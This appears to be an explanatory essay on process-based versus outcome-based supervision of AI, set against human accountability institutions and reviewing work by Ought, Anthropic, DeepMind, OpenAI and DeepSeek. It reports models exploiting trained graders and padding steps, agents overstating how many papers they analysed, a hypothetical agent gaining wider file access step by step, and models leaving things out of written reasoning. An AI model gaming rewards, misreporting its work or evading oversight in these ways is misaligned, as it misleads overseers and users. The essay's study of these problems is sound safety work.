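# How advocates of process-based AI supervision have argued from human institutions

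## What process supervision is and which human institutions it is compared with

Process-based supervision means training or judging an AI system by the quality of its steps or plans, while outcome-based supervision means training or judging it by its final results alone. The research group Ought set out the contrast in a 2022 essay, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches experimentally at the AI laboratory DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

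Advocates of process-based supervision expect it to make AI systems safer and more reliable, and they often explain why by comparing it with the supervision of people. Organizations have always had to supervise employees, contractors and experts whose work they could not fully check, and many do so by looking at how people go about the job. Advocates reason that if this helps with people, it should help with AI. The strength of this argument depends on details that the comparisons tend to skip, including what a supervisor scores when judging each step.

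### One calculation, scored two ways

A square floor measures 200 centimetres on each side. Tiles cost £15 per square metre, delivery costs £10, and the customer has a £5 voucher. Suppose an AI system works out the bill like this:

1. Each side is 200 ÷ 100 = 2 metres.
2. Area is length plus width, so the floor covers 2 + 2 = 4 square metres.
3. The tiles cost 4 × 15 = £60.
4. With delivery, the bill is 60 + 10 = £70.
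5. With the voucher, it is 70 − 5 = £65.

The £65 bill is correct, but step 2 adds the sides instead of multiplying them, and gives the right area only because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. On a floor with sides of 3 metres, the same method gives 6 square metres instead of 9. A supervisor who reads the steps can mark step 2 wrong, while one who looks only at the answer approves the work and, in training, makes the faulty method more likely next time.

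Developers turn such verdicts into a reward, a number that the training procedure uses to make similar outputs more or less likely in future. Write $y$ for the final answer and $r_t$ for the score of step $t$ in a solution with $T$ steps. In a simplified form of the notation in the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two signals are:

$$R_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

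Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check answers, but a single score for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. Step scores show where the error is, but producing them requires judging every step.

Researchers combine step scores in different ways, and the choice matters. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), an experiment with small language models on school mathematics, uses the share of steps that are correct. It also tries weighted mixtures of that share with the outcome reward. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts a chain of reasoning as correct only if every step is correct. If a grader rejects step 2 and accepts the other four, the floor calculation scores as follows.

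| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 |
| Share of correct steps | 0.8 |
| Equal mixture of final answer and share of correct steps | 0.9 |
| Every step must be correct | 0 |

Even accepting the other four steps is debatable. Jia and colleagues argue that steps after an error inherit it, so they label all the reasoning up to each point rather than each step by itself. Under that rule, step 1 passes and steps 2 to 5 fail, even though the arithmetic in steps 3 to 5 is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of mathematical reasoning, supervised each solution only up to its first wrong step. All of these schemes count as process-based supervision, but a result about one may not hold for another.

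Real systems do make mistakes like the one in step 2. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a model trained only on final answers reasoned that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12 face masks. Human raters found at least one wrong step in about a fifth of that model's solutions with correct final answers. The rate varies with the model and the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers from invalid reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics but frequent when models had to judge which of two responses was better. Much of the work that people supervise in offices and hospitals is arguably more like judging two responses than solving an equation, so mathematics may understate how often good results come from bad reasoning.

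### Accountability in people

Scholars of government and psychologists call the human side of the comparison accountability. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. A polite conversation about the work is not enough either, because for Bovens the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information.

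Sometimes the forum is also the principal, who delegates a task, and the actor is the agent, who carries it out. For example, a parliament delegates authority to a minister. Supervision is hard because the agent often knows more about the work and can cut corners without the principal seeing. But Bovens notes that many forums are not principals. A court did not hire the official who appears before it, and a professional association did not hire the doctor whose conduct it reviews.

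*An Interactionist View of Accountability* lists procedures, performance and outcomes as things an actor's account can cover. Psychologists distinguish more sharply between process accountability, the expectation of having to justify how one reached a judgement or did a job, and outcome accountability, the expectation of being judged on results alone. A fund manager under outcome accountability answers for the year's return, while under process accountability she answers for how she chose the investments. In the second case, her employer may want a completed checklist or simply a good explanation, but a bad year does not count against her if her reasoning was sound. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarizes 266 experiments on accountability in general, published between 1970 and 2016.

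Process accountability and process-based supervision affect behaviour differently, though. Process accountability can change a person's behaviour before anyone asks a question, because people who expect awkward questions prepare for them. In process-based supervision, developers train a system by adjusting it after it has produced a step. A trained system might come to behave as if it expected a review, but that would have to be tested by experiment.

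### The five comparisons

Advocates have compared process-based supervision with at least five human arrangements.

- The first is auditable work, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, which in Ought's telling engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.
- Another is coaching: the AI company Anthropic, in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), describes an expert who teaches a learner good methods, during practice rounds in which success may hardly matter.
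- In managerial approval, a manager judges a plan before anyone carries it out, much as a supervisor judges an AI system's proposed next step in the version of the idea that *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* attributes to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.
- A bureaucracy splits a large job into narrow tasks with set procedures, so that a supervisor can check each piece without trusting any one worker with the whole.
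- Professional standards let a medical or legal body judge practitioners by whether they followed accepted practice, since a careful doctor can still lose a patient.

These five comparisons involve more than one mechanism. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor explains past conduct. An audit fits that description, but a manager's approval of a plan fits it poorly because the manager judges the plan before anyone acts on it. We may therefore learn little about such approval from experiments on people who must justify themselves afterwards. Bureaucracy and professional standards also differ. *Reimagining Accountability in K-12 Education*, a review of research relevant to American school policy, treats rule-based and professional accountability as separate forms that motivate people differently. Evidence that professional norms improve teaching would therefore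 not show that detailed rules also improve it.

### How to test an argument from analogy

Each comparison supports an argument that an AI arrangement will work because it resembles a human institution that works. Resemblance alone proves little. The argument also needs a feature that explains why the human institution succeeds, a reason to think the AI arrangement has that feature, and a conclusion that the feature supports.

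A tennis coach helps because she knows better strokes than the learner does and can see when the learner departs from them. Process supervision likewise needs people who can tell a good step from a bad one. Ordinary graders can do this for school mathematics, but AI training may lack such supervisors for chip design. Uesato and colleagues point out that developers can optimize a chip layout for measured quantities such as power consumption and area, whereas judging the separate design decisions takes detailed expert knowledge. Once a system designs better chips than the experts do, even they can't coach it unless people find some way to extend their own understanding. Anthropic allowed for this limit, describing the approach as promising for systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities".

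Experience with coaches shows, at most, that people often learn a skill better when someone corrects their method. Anthropic lists different benefits for process supervision. It says that human experts will continue to understand the steps AI systems take, and that training will not reward systems for succeeding by inscrutable or harmful means, or for pursuing sub-goals such as deception and acquiring resources. These claims may be true, but they need their own argument, because coaches are hired to improve a player's skill rather than to keep the player honest.

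An analogy between human institutions and AI supervision can hold despite differences between people and AI systems. For instance, an AI system draws no salary, but that matters only where pay is part of what makes the institution work. Some differences favour the AI case. A developer can run the same system several times from the same starting point and compare the plans it proposes, which a manager cannot do with an employee.

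### Three conclusions that advocates run together

The coaching example depends on a distinction that applies to all five comparisons. People who recommend process-based supervision may mean that it gives better judgements, that it makes work easier to check, or that it removes incentives to cheat, and any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Lightman and colleagues make versions of all three in one paper. They say that their step-trained grader picks correct solutions more often, that supervising steps encourages reasoning people can interpret, and that it is "inherently safer" than using outcomes as a proxy for good behaviour.

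The claim about better judgements is that a system, or a person, gets more things right when the process is supervised. On grade-school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues found that training on final answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers as training on worked solutions, but left more errors in the reasoning. The extra labelling would therefore be of little benefit to someone who wants only the answer, but of more use to a teacher who wants to show pupils the working. Step scores can also reduce accuracy. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a known failure in which step scores favour fluent but incorrect solutions, and proposes using them only together with a check on the final answer.

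How easily work can be checked depends on its legibility, the degree to which a supervisor can understand the work from what is shown of it. Anyone who reads the floor calculation can find the mistake in seconds, but nobody could find it from "£65" alone. Legible steps may still be wrong, and a correct result may come from steps that no reader can follow. A supervisor might sensibly accept some loss of accuracy in return for work that people can inspect, or might refuse to, because the choice depends on priorities that evidence on accuracy cannot settle.

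The claim about cheating concerns what training rewards. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction over many conversations. Such an assistant can raise its score by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If evaluators instead score each action by itself, the nudge may still change what users want later, but that change adds nothing to the reward for the nudge, so training does not select for it. This argument does not depend on the system being more accurate or easier to read. It does require evaluators to score each step without waiting to see its later results, because otherwise they would be supervising outcomes again.

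The argument also covers only one kind of cheating. Process supervision removes the gain from interfering with the world after a step, but a system can still gain from a step that looks better than it is. This problem is worse when the evaluator is itself a trained model, as it often is because human labels are expensive. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that systems trained directly on such a model's scores can exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. This may partly explain why technical guides disagree about whether scoring steps makes gaming harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists step-scoring models as harder to game than models that score only the answer, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes process rewards as easier to game if developers specify them badly. In the floor calculation, a grader who checked only the arithmetic would pass step 2, since 2 + 2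 is 4, and training on that grader's scores would reinforce the same mistake as training on the answer.

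## Ought's argument: work can be trusted when its steps are understood

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote Ought's essay in April 2022 to explain why their non-profit had committed itself to process-based systems. They begin with how people come to trust a piece of work and go on to draw two conclusions about AI. Set out in order, the argument is:

1. People trust some work because they understand what each part does and how the parts fit together, even if they have never seen results from very similar work.
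2. Designers can divide AI work into parts that people understand in the same way.
3. People can therefore trust AI with tasks whose results are unavailable, such as forecasts over decades, policy decisions and theoretical research.
4. Since nobody trains such a system on its final results, it has no outcome measure to game.

Ought supports its opening claim with three examples. The first is engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope. Programmers likewise expect an algorithm to behave as intended because they have reasoned about each function and line. Archaeologists trust their estimate of the age of the first stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment. Iron-bearing minerals in the sediment preserve the polarity of the earth's magnetic field from when the layer formed, which helps to date it.

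Ought considers dividing up AI work the fundamental problem still to solve. Designers have to turn a long task into many short ones, each meaningful by itself, so that people can demonstrate or grade them separately. Ought calls this factored cognition. A system may have visible components that aren't meaningful by themselves. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts how a move will change it, and another that evaluates positions and suggests moves. But training adjusts all three networks together to win games, so none of them has to represent anything a person would recognize.

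The claim about gaming rests on the difference between seeming good and being good. Developers cannot write down a goal such as "cause no side effects that we would regret if we understood them", so they train on substitutes they can measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect a capable enough system to raise its score by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than doing the work. They think people may avoid this if they understand each component's role and have reasons to believe it fills that role well.

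Beyond AI, Ought also wants to learn how to build institutions that decide correctly when outcomes are unavailable. A government choosing where to bury nuclear waste, for example, cannot wait ten thousand years to see whether the site leaks. Ought sees making good decisions where people cannot easily learn from failure as part of a broader effort to advance reason and wisdom.

### From "internal supervision" to the 2022 essay

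Stuhlmüller made an earlier version of this argument in *Factored Cognition*, a 2018 Ought talk. He contrasted external supervision, which rewards a system for succeeding at tasks, with "internal supervision", which also covers the thinking that leads to the result. He argued that whether a system is really trying to help depends on how it makes decisions, which people don't observe when they train it on success. If a system reasoned only in steps that people endorse, it could cause harm only through a series of those steps. He called this "far from a guarantee" but a much better starting point.

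In a later note, Stuhlmüller said that the talk had mixed up three ideas. The first is training an agent to take steps that an expert would approve. The second is distillation, which trains a network to give the same answers as a large tree of people who each do a small piece of the thinking. The third is examining the distilled network's internals to check that it learned faithfully. A distilled network copies the people's answers without following their steps, so a supervisor who has approved every step in the tree has still not seen how the network reaches its answers. One reader of Ought's talk asked why anyone should write out small steps if training then discards them.

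The 2022 essay partly answers this by keeping the task divided in the finished system. In its example of a search engine, designers split the question of whether a page is trustworthy into smaller ones, such as whether its author is an expert in the field, and train a separate network for each. A supervisor can then see which answer was wrong, though not how the network produced it.

### A literature review, step by step

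Ought's example of good process is a literature review by someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt. The table illustrates the procedure with an invented question and invented numbers.

| Step | In this case | What the step leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the question | Would a daily iron tablet make a tired adult with low iron less tired within three months? | Whether tiredness is the effect that matters most to this person |
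| Search for candidate papers | The search finds 60 papers | How many relevant papers it missed |
| Ask whether each study fits the question and the person, whether it is a randomized trial or a pooled analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable | 20 studies fit, 6 of those are randomized, and 2 of those have no serious flaw | Whether another careful reader would have kept the same 2 |
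| Discard studies that fail on any count | 58 papers go | Whether the discarded studies point the other way |
| Summarize the evidence that remains | Both trials found slightly less tiredness | Whether two trials are enough to act on |
| If no studies remain, relax the question and search again | Not needed here | Whether an answer to the relaxed question would still apply to this person |

A reader who doubts the conclusion can object to a particular step, for example because the search terms left out heavy periods as a cause of low iron. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that the process is far from great. The last step has a weakness because a reviewer who keeps relaxing the question will eventually find studies, but they may concern people quite unlike the one who asked.

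The review also depends heavily on outcomes. Each trial records what happened when researchers gave iron to some people and not to others, so the reviewer relies on their experience instead of her own. She can justify her preference for randomized trials partly by reasoning, because if chance decides who gets the tablets, healthier people can't choose them more often. But researchers have to compare flawed studies with better ones to learn how badly a particular flaw distorts a trial's result.

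### How much of the trust comes from earlier results

Earlier outcomes matter in the essay's other examples too. Nobody had deployed the Webb telescope in space before, but engineers understand motors and latches partly because they have watched them work and fail. Programmers run code as well as reason about it, and most have seen a program fail after they had convinced themselves it was right. In the archaeologists' case, Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so a layer's polarity is compatible with many ages. The polarity helps date the layer only when researchers can match it to a sequence of reversals they have already dated by other means.

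Ought's wording allows for this, because the essay says only that people have not observed final results "for very similar tasks", and a test of a latch is not a final result for a space telescope. Still, the examples show only that people can trust an untested whole if they have tested its parts and understand how the parts combine. The argument needs the broader claim that understanding can replace testing altogether.

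AI systems depend on testing even more than telescopes do. Ought concedes that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent, because training sets its internal values to whatever makes the whole network perform well. An engineer can explain why a latch holds, but nobody can yet explain as well why a language model judges a trial's risk of bias correctly. Understanding helps people arrange the steps, but they trust the model with each one mainly because it has done well on similar steps before.

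The rest of the argument is still useful. A thirty-year forecast can't be checked against the outcome today, but it may rest on hundreds of smaller judgements that people can check now, such as whether a study supports a claim. If an AI system makes those judgements reliably and combines them soundly, its forecast deserves more trust than one given without any reasoning.

Reliable parts do not guarantee a reliable whole, though. Suppose a review needs 20 judgements, each with a 98% chance of being right, and a single error spoils the answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

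$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

Designers can improve on this by having several judgements cover the same point, but that helps less if one model makes them all and misses the same thing each time.

Work may also go wrong when its steps are combined, even if each step is correct. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a later Ought paper, cites an experiment by Ofir Press and colleagues on questions that models could answer by combining simpler facts. Even when the models answered every sub-question correctly, they got about 40% of the full questions wrong. The gap narrowed when the models wrote out the sub-questions and answered them first, which favours Ought's approach, but it did not disappear.

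### Ought's own test used an answer key

*Iterated Decomposition* describes how Ought applied these ideas to Elicit, its AI research assistant, which answers questions about academic papers. A developer starts with a simple program that divides a task between calls to a language model, and runs it on papers for which people have written correct answers. She uses a tool called ICE to find the step that caused each error, then rewrites or subdivides that step and runs the program again. Accuracy on papers held back for testing rose on every task.

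| Task | Simple program | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a medical trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups that received different treatments | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

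The last result is encouraging for applying a process to new problems, because the developers had worked out the method on medical trials. The description of placebos, by contrast, is based on only 20 test cases.

Reppert and colleagues state that the supervisor always had access to the correct answer. Their experiment therefore shows that visible steps help people improve a program when outcomes are available. For example, the simple program failed to notice that 14 trials used a placebo, and the record of its steps showed that each time it had not selected the passage that said so most clearly. Without the correct answers, however, the developers would not have known which 14 records to read.

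Comparison with the answer key also showed that some sensible-looking steps did not help. To decide whether a trial used a placebo, the improved program combined two methods. The first imitated the developers' own reasoning by identifying the treatment groups, looking for a placebo group, and checking whether participants could tell which group they were in. The second assessed what each paragraph implied and combined the results. Almost all the improvement came from the second method. Whenever the first found a likely placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have known their group, so its result was inconclusive. In another task, the developers added a step that reread the selected passages together and dropped the unnecessary ones. This raised accuracy at listing experiments from 55% to 60%, but lowered it from 78% to 70% for treatment groups and from 61% to 54% for how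 well participants kept to the treatment.

On the easiest task, deciding whether a study used a placebo, a crude rule that searched for words such as "open-label" and "placebo" was right 94% of the time, against 98% for the full program. The rule could describe the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases, so the full program was worth the extra work mainly for harder questions.

The argument about gaming still applies even though the developers chose between programs partly by their accuracy, because a person had to think of each change and understand it. That puts far less pressure on a system to find tricks than automatic training does. This protection may not last, because Reppert and colleagues expect language models eventually to design the steps, diagnose the errors and revise the programs themselves. If those models chose revisions only for their scores against an answer key, the incentive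 to find tricks would return.

### What Ought concedes

Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most practical systems to mix process-based and outcome-based supervision. An AI business adviser, for instance, could learn to propose actions that a human supervisor judges good in advance, then use predicted long-term results to choose between proposals that look equally good. They also place the engineer Eric Drexler's scheme for specialized AI services between the two kinds of supervision. Ought thinks we would be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transforms the economy.

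Ought's more damaging concession is that developers can almost always improve a divided system on any single measure by training all its parts together, although the parts then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, researchers began with structured systems and replaced them with ones trained end to end, which worked much better. *Iterated Decomposition* predicts that, without better tools for process supervision, outcome-based training will "eventually crush" it on performance.

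Ought hoped that process-based systems might resist this pressure. One component would propose a change that improved overall results, and another would reject the change if it left some part without a clear role. A reader of Ought's essay asked why the people who maintain a system would keep such a rule when they could get better results by dropping it. The reader thought lower cost was more likely to protect process-based systems, since robot makers could share a general vision network instead of each training a complete system. Another reader answered that maintainers have their own reason to be cautious, because a system tuned only for results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions. On these accounts, the survival of process-based systems depends on what customers will pay for, and Elicit has since had to find that out.

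### Elicit and auditable steps today

Elicit is now a company, co-founded by Stuhlmüller and Byun. In October 2023 it described its product as built on process supervision and bet that process-based systems would come to dominate. By January 2025, when reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning were improving fast, Elicit's *Against RL* granted that the technique still had many successes ahead, but warned that it was opaque and encouraged systems to exploit their reward. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) presents process supervision as one of several ways to make hard-to-verify tasks easy to verify, alongside consistency checks and tracing claims to their sources.

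Stuhlmüller still thinks the original problem is real. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he describes asking several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many they had analysed, they admitted that they had not analysed 100. He blames training that rewards convincing outputs. Elicit's remedy is a small programming language in which its agent writes a plan, such as screening every paper and then extracting data from each. Software then carries out the plan, so the ten-thousandth paper goes through the same process as the first. This guarantees that the agent does not skip a step, though it may still perform the step badly.

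Both founders now favor ways of checking AI work that don't require people to read every step. Byun says in the same interview that they learned from ICE how badly reading every step scales. She prefers independent checks, such as testing how far a conclusion changes when its inputs change. Stuhlmüller would like AI systems to supply certificates of reasoning, which would let someone check an argument without watching it being produced, much as a mathematician checks a proof. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the choice between checking outputs and checking process is "still open".

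When Elicit launched a new version of its systematic review tool in May 2026, it advertised a process that users can audit at every step, and supported the claim with outcome figures. It reported, for example, that its abstract screening keeps 97% of relevant papers and rejects 93% of irrelevant ones. For searching, Elicit offers keyword queries, which anyone can repeat exactly, and a search by meaning, which it describes as less transparent but potentially more comprehensive. Users can run both, so they don't have to miss relevant papers in order to use a method they can inspect.

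Stuhlmüller also sees a lasting need for process in searching. If a user asks whether any published paper refutes a claim and the system answers no, the answer gives the user nothing to check. The user needs evidence that the search would have found such a paper if it existed. Elicit has evidence of this kind. Across 888 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, a single search by meaning found 95% of the studies the reviewers had included. That figure comes from questions people had already answered, and it leaves out any studies that both the search and the reviewers missed.

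## The case made at AI laboratories: coaching and graded steps

Ought wanted people to trust an AI product because they could inspect its parts. AI laboratories had the different task of training a single large model, which Anthropic compared to teaching a skill rather than auditing work.

In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic contrasted learning by trial and error with learning from a coach. Someone who knows what success looks like can try strategies until one works, ideally one that takes little effort. Anthropic thought it was often better for an expert to coach the learner in the methods the expert follows. As learners improve, they may ask the coach whether new strategies of their own would work even better. Their goal is to master individual processes that they can then use to succeed.

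The three safety benefits that Anthropic hoped for each depend on a further condition, which the coaching comparison does not supply.

| Expected benefit | Anthropic's reason | What also has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Experts keep understanding the steps AI systems take | Someone has to justify a process to humans before training encourages it | The justification matches what the system really does |
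| Training does not reward success by inscrutable or harmful means | Rewards depend only on how effective and comprehensible the process is | Graders can judge effectiveness without waiting for results |
| Training does not reward deception or the pursuit of resources | Humans or their proxies mark down each such step | Graders can recognize the step when they see it by itself |

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. An AI agent might ask for slightly wider access to a company's files at each of ten steps and give a sensible reason each time. A grader who saw each request on its own could approve them all.

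Anthropic qualified its claims for process-oriented training. It said the method addresses many safety concerns "at least on a conceptual level", and that it wanted to find the method's limitations and study mixtures with outcome-based training. It called the approach perhaps the most promising path to safe systems, but only for capabilities up to somewhat beyond human level. Another passage in the same essay suggests why supervision gets harder past that point, noting that a chess novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Anthropic thought the most promising approach for systems that exceed human abilities might be to have AI systems help supervise them.

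Anthropic also expected that if process-oriented learning and better supervision worked well, models would appear safe even on very hard tests. This could mean either that the models were safe or that they had only learned to appear safe. Anthropic looked to research on models' internal workings to tell the two apart.

### What a coach knows that a grader may not

A good tennis coach can usually play the stroke she teaches, or once could, and she knows which strokes win from watching thousands of matches. A person who grades an AI system's steps may be unable to carry out those steps or to tell which ones lead to good results.

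Graders in the two founding experiments had correct answers to check against. At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues showed them a complete reference solution to each problem. At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions to avoid favouring one route, but gave graders the correct final answer to help them resolve misunderstandings. Candidates for the OpenAI study first had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk on the study, said that many recruits were doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted a job rather like being a teaching assistant. He expected harder mathematics to require scarcer and more expensive experts.

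Outside mathematics there may be no answer key and no agreed method. When an AI agent browses websites or edits files, it is often unclear whether a particular action was right. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers then have to estimate an action's worth from eventual outcomes. Coaches also rely on outcomes, since their advice draws on the results of earlier matches, but they apply their own judgement and can refuse to teach a method that works. A cycling coach may know that doping wins races and still forbid it. The safety benefits Anthropic describes depend on that refusal, so a grader needs to know which methods are acceptable as well as which ones succeed. The same is true of an overseer who scores proposed steps by their expected value, as in Google DeepMind's method MONA.

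### DeepMind's comparison on school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Some versions learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, the closest thing in the experiment to a coach's demonstration. Others saw five worked examples and then learned only from whether their final answers were right.

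Each version generated 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers chose one by taking the most common answer or by using a grader, a second model trained to score solutions. An outcome grader was trained on final answers alone, while a step grader was trained on human labels for 1,560 solutions. For each version, people then read solutions that had reached the correct answer on 200 problems and looked for wrong steps.

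| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

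The worked solutions made a large difference to the reasoning, but replacing the outcome grader with a step grader made little difference. Human raters also disagreed a good deal. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. For worked solutions the range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap. If people disagree this much about steps in school arithmetic, they will probably disagree more about those in a legal argument.

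The outcome grader did well because it had, surprisingly, learned to judge the steps. It was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right, but its verdicts agreed with human labels on the steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a good step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. When they trained a model on this grader's scores, without any worked solutions beyond the five examples, the share of correct answers that contained wrong steps fell to 5.5%.

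A grader can learn good method from results, much as a coach does from matches, provided that bad methods usually lead to bad results. This holds in mathematics, where a wrong step tends to spoil the answer, but Uesato and colleagues warn that it may not hold elsewhere. In their example of the assistant that nudges its users, a grader trained on satisfaction scores could learn to approve of the nudging.

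### OpenAI's comparison on harder mathematics

Lightman and colleagues worked with GPT-4 and MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. Human labelers marked each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but did not advance the solution, or were subtly misleading. The final dataset held about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that the current step-grading model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model must have missed a mistake in each one.

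The trained step grader estimated the probability that each step was correct and scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities, so a single doubtful step could give the whole solution a low score. The researchers tested it by having it choose among many attempts at each of 500 problems. They repeated the test on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams that GPT-4 could not have seen. The table combines their results with two figures for MATH that Lightman gave in his talk.

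| Method of choosing | MATH problems solved | Recent exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome grader | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Step grader | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The comparison was imperfect because the two graders had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large step grader in place of human labellers and training all the small graders on identical solutions. Step labels produced better graders at every quantity of data. Outcome labels worked better when the large grader rejected solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, but still not as well as step labels. Part of the advantage therefore came from no longer rewarding lucky answers, and the rest probably from showing where each mistake was. The researchers think DeepMind found a smaller difference because it had collected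 far fewer step labels.

OpenAI concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. In its announcement of the study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the company qualified this claim with "at least in the math domain" and said it did not know how broadly the result would generalize.

The experiment was also narrower than that conclusion because Lightman and colleagues never used the step grader to train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that it could pick the best of many finished attempts, which is more like judging an audition than coaching a performer. In his talk, Lightman said it was an open question how to use the labels to train models to write better solutions.

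Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that process-based approaches "select for reasoning steps that humans understand". Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that step supervision "more directly rewards models for following a human-endorsed chain-of-thought", a chain of thought being the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The OpenAI researchers did not measure whether training on such rewards makes a model's reasoning more acceptable to people. The DeepMind researchers measured errors in reasoning, but they presented their argument about manipulation as an untested motivation. They also cautioned that written reasoning need not represent what happens inside the model.

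Neither paper compares its method with coaching, management or any other human institution. Both base their findings on measurements, and their discussions of safety draw on earlier arguments by AI researchers, including Ought's essay. Their results therefore do not depend on the coaching comparison and do little to support it.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step graders

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried step graders while developing a model that reasons at length before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on that model, it listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

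- General reasoning does not divide neatly into steps.
- It is hard to tell whether a given step is correct. People cannot label enough steps, and automatic labels may not be good enough.
- A model in training learns to exploit a grader that is itself a trained model, and retraining the grader costs computing power and complicates the work.

The problem with automatic labels also affects the safety argument. *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of step grading for systems that look up documents, describes how researchers replaced human labellers with repeated trials. Software continues a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If seven out of ten continuations succeed, the step might score 0.7. Each step's score is therefore based on outcomes. In the floor calculation, the faulty step 2 would score well because it leads to the correct bill.

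Other researchers had already seen models exploit step graders. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that some small models learned to write nonsense or unnecessary steps. Adding up step scores rewards padding. Five steps that score 0.9 each earn 4.5 in total, while ten earn 9, even if the extra five do nothing. The researchers reduced the problem by limiting how much reward a model could collect.

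DeepSeek found step graders good at ranking finished solutions and at guiding a search, which fits OpenAI's result, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. For reasoning tasks, it avoided all graders that were themselves trained models, including those that judged outcomes. It relied instead on fixed rules, such as comparing a number with the correct answer or running code against tests.

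DeepSeek used those rules, and a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, to train a first version called R1-Zero. The model's success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had skipped the usual stage of imitating human solutions because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, and it argued that imitation caps a model's performance at the level of its human examples. Anthropic had also been cautious about how far human teaching would reach, but out of concern for safety, while DeepSeek trained without a teacher to get better performance. Anthropic's essay was still on its website in August 2026 with the coaching passage unrevised.

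R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so it lacked the first benefit that Anthropic had hoped to get from coaching. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, so legibility did carry a small alignment tax here. After training on the first readable examples, the model's competition score fell to 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. Later training raised it to 79.8%.

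R1 also learned from trained graders on general requests, where no rule could check the answer. One grader scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Another checked both the reasoning and the summary for harmful content. Penalties on written reasoning, however, can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning while still doing them. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because the model began to exploit them with longer training.

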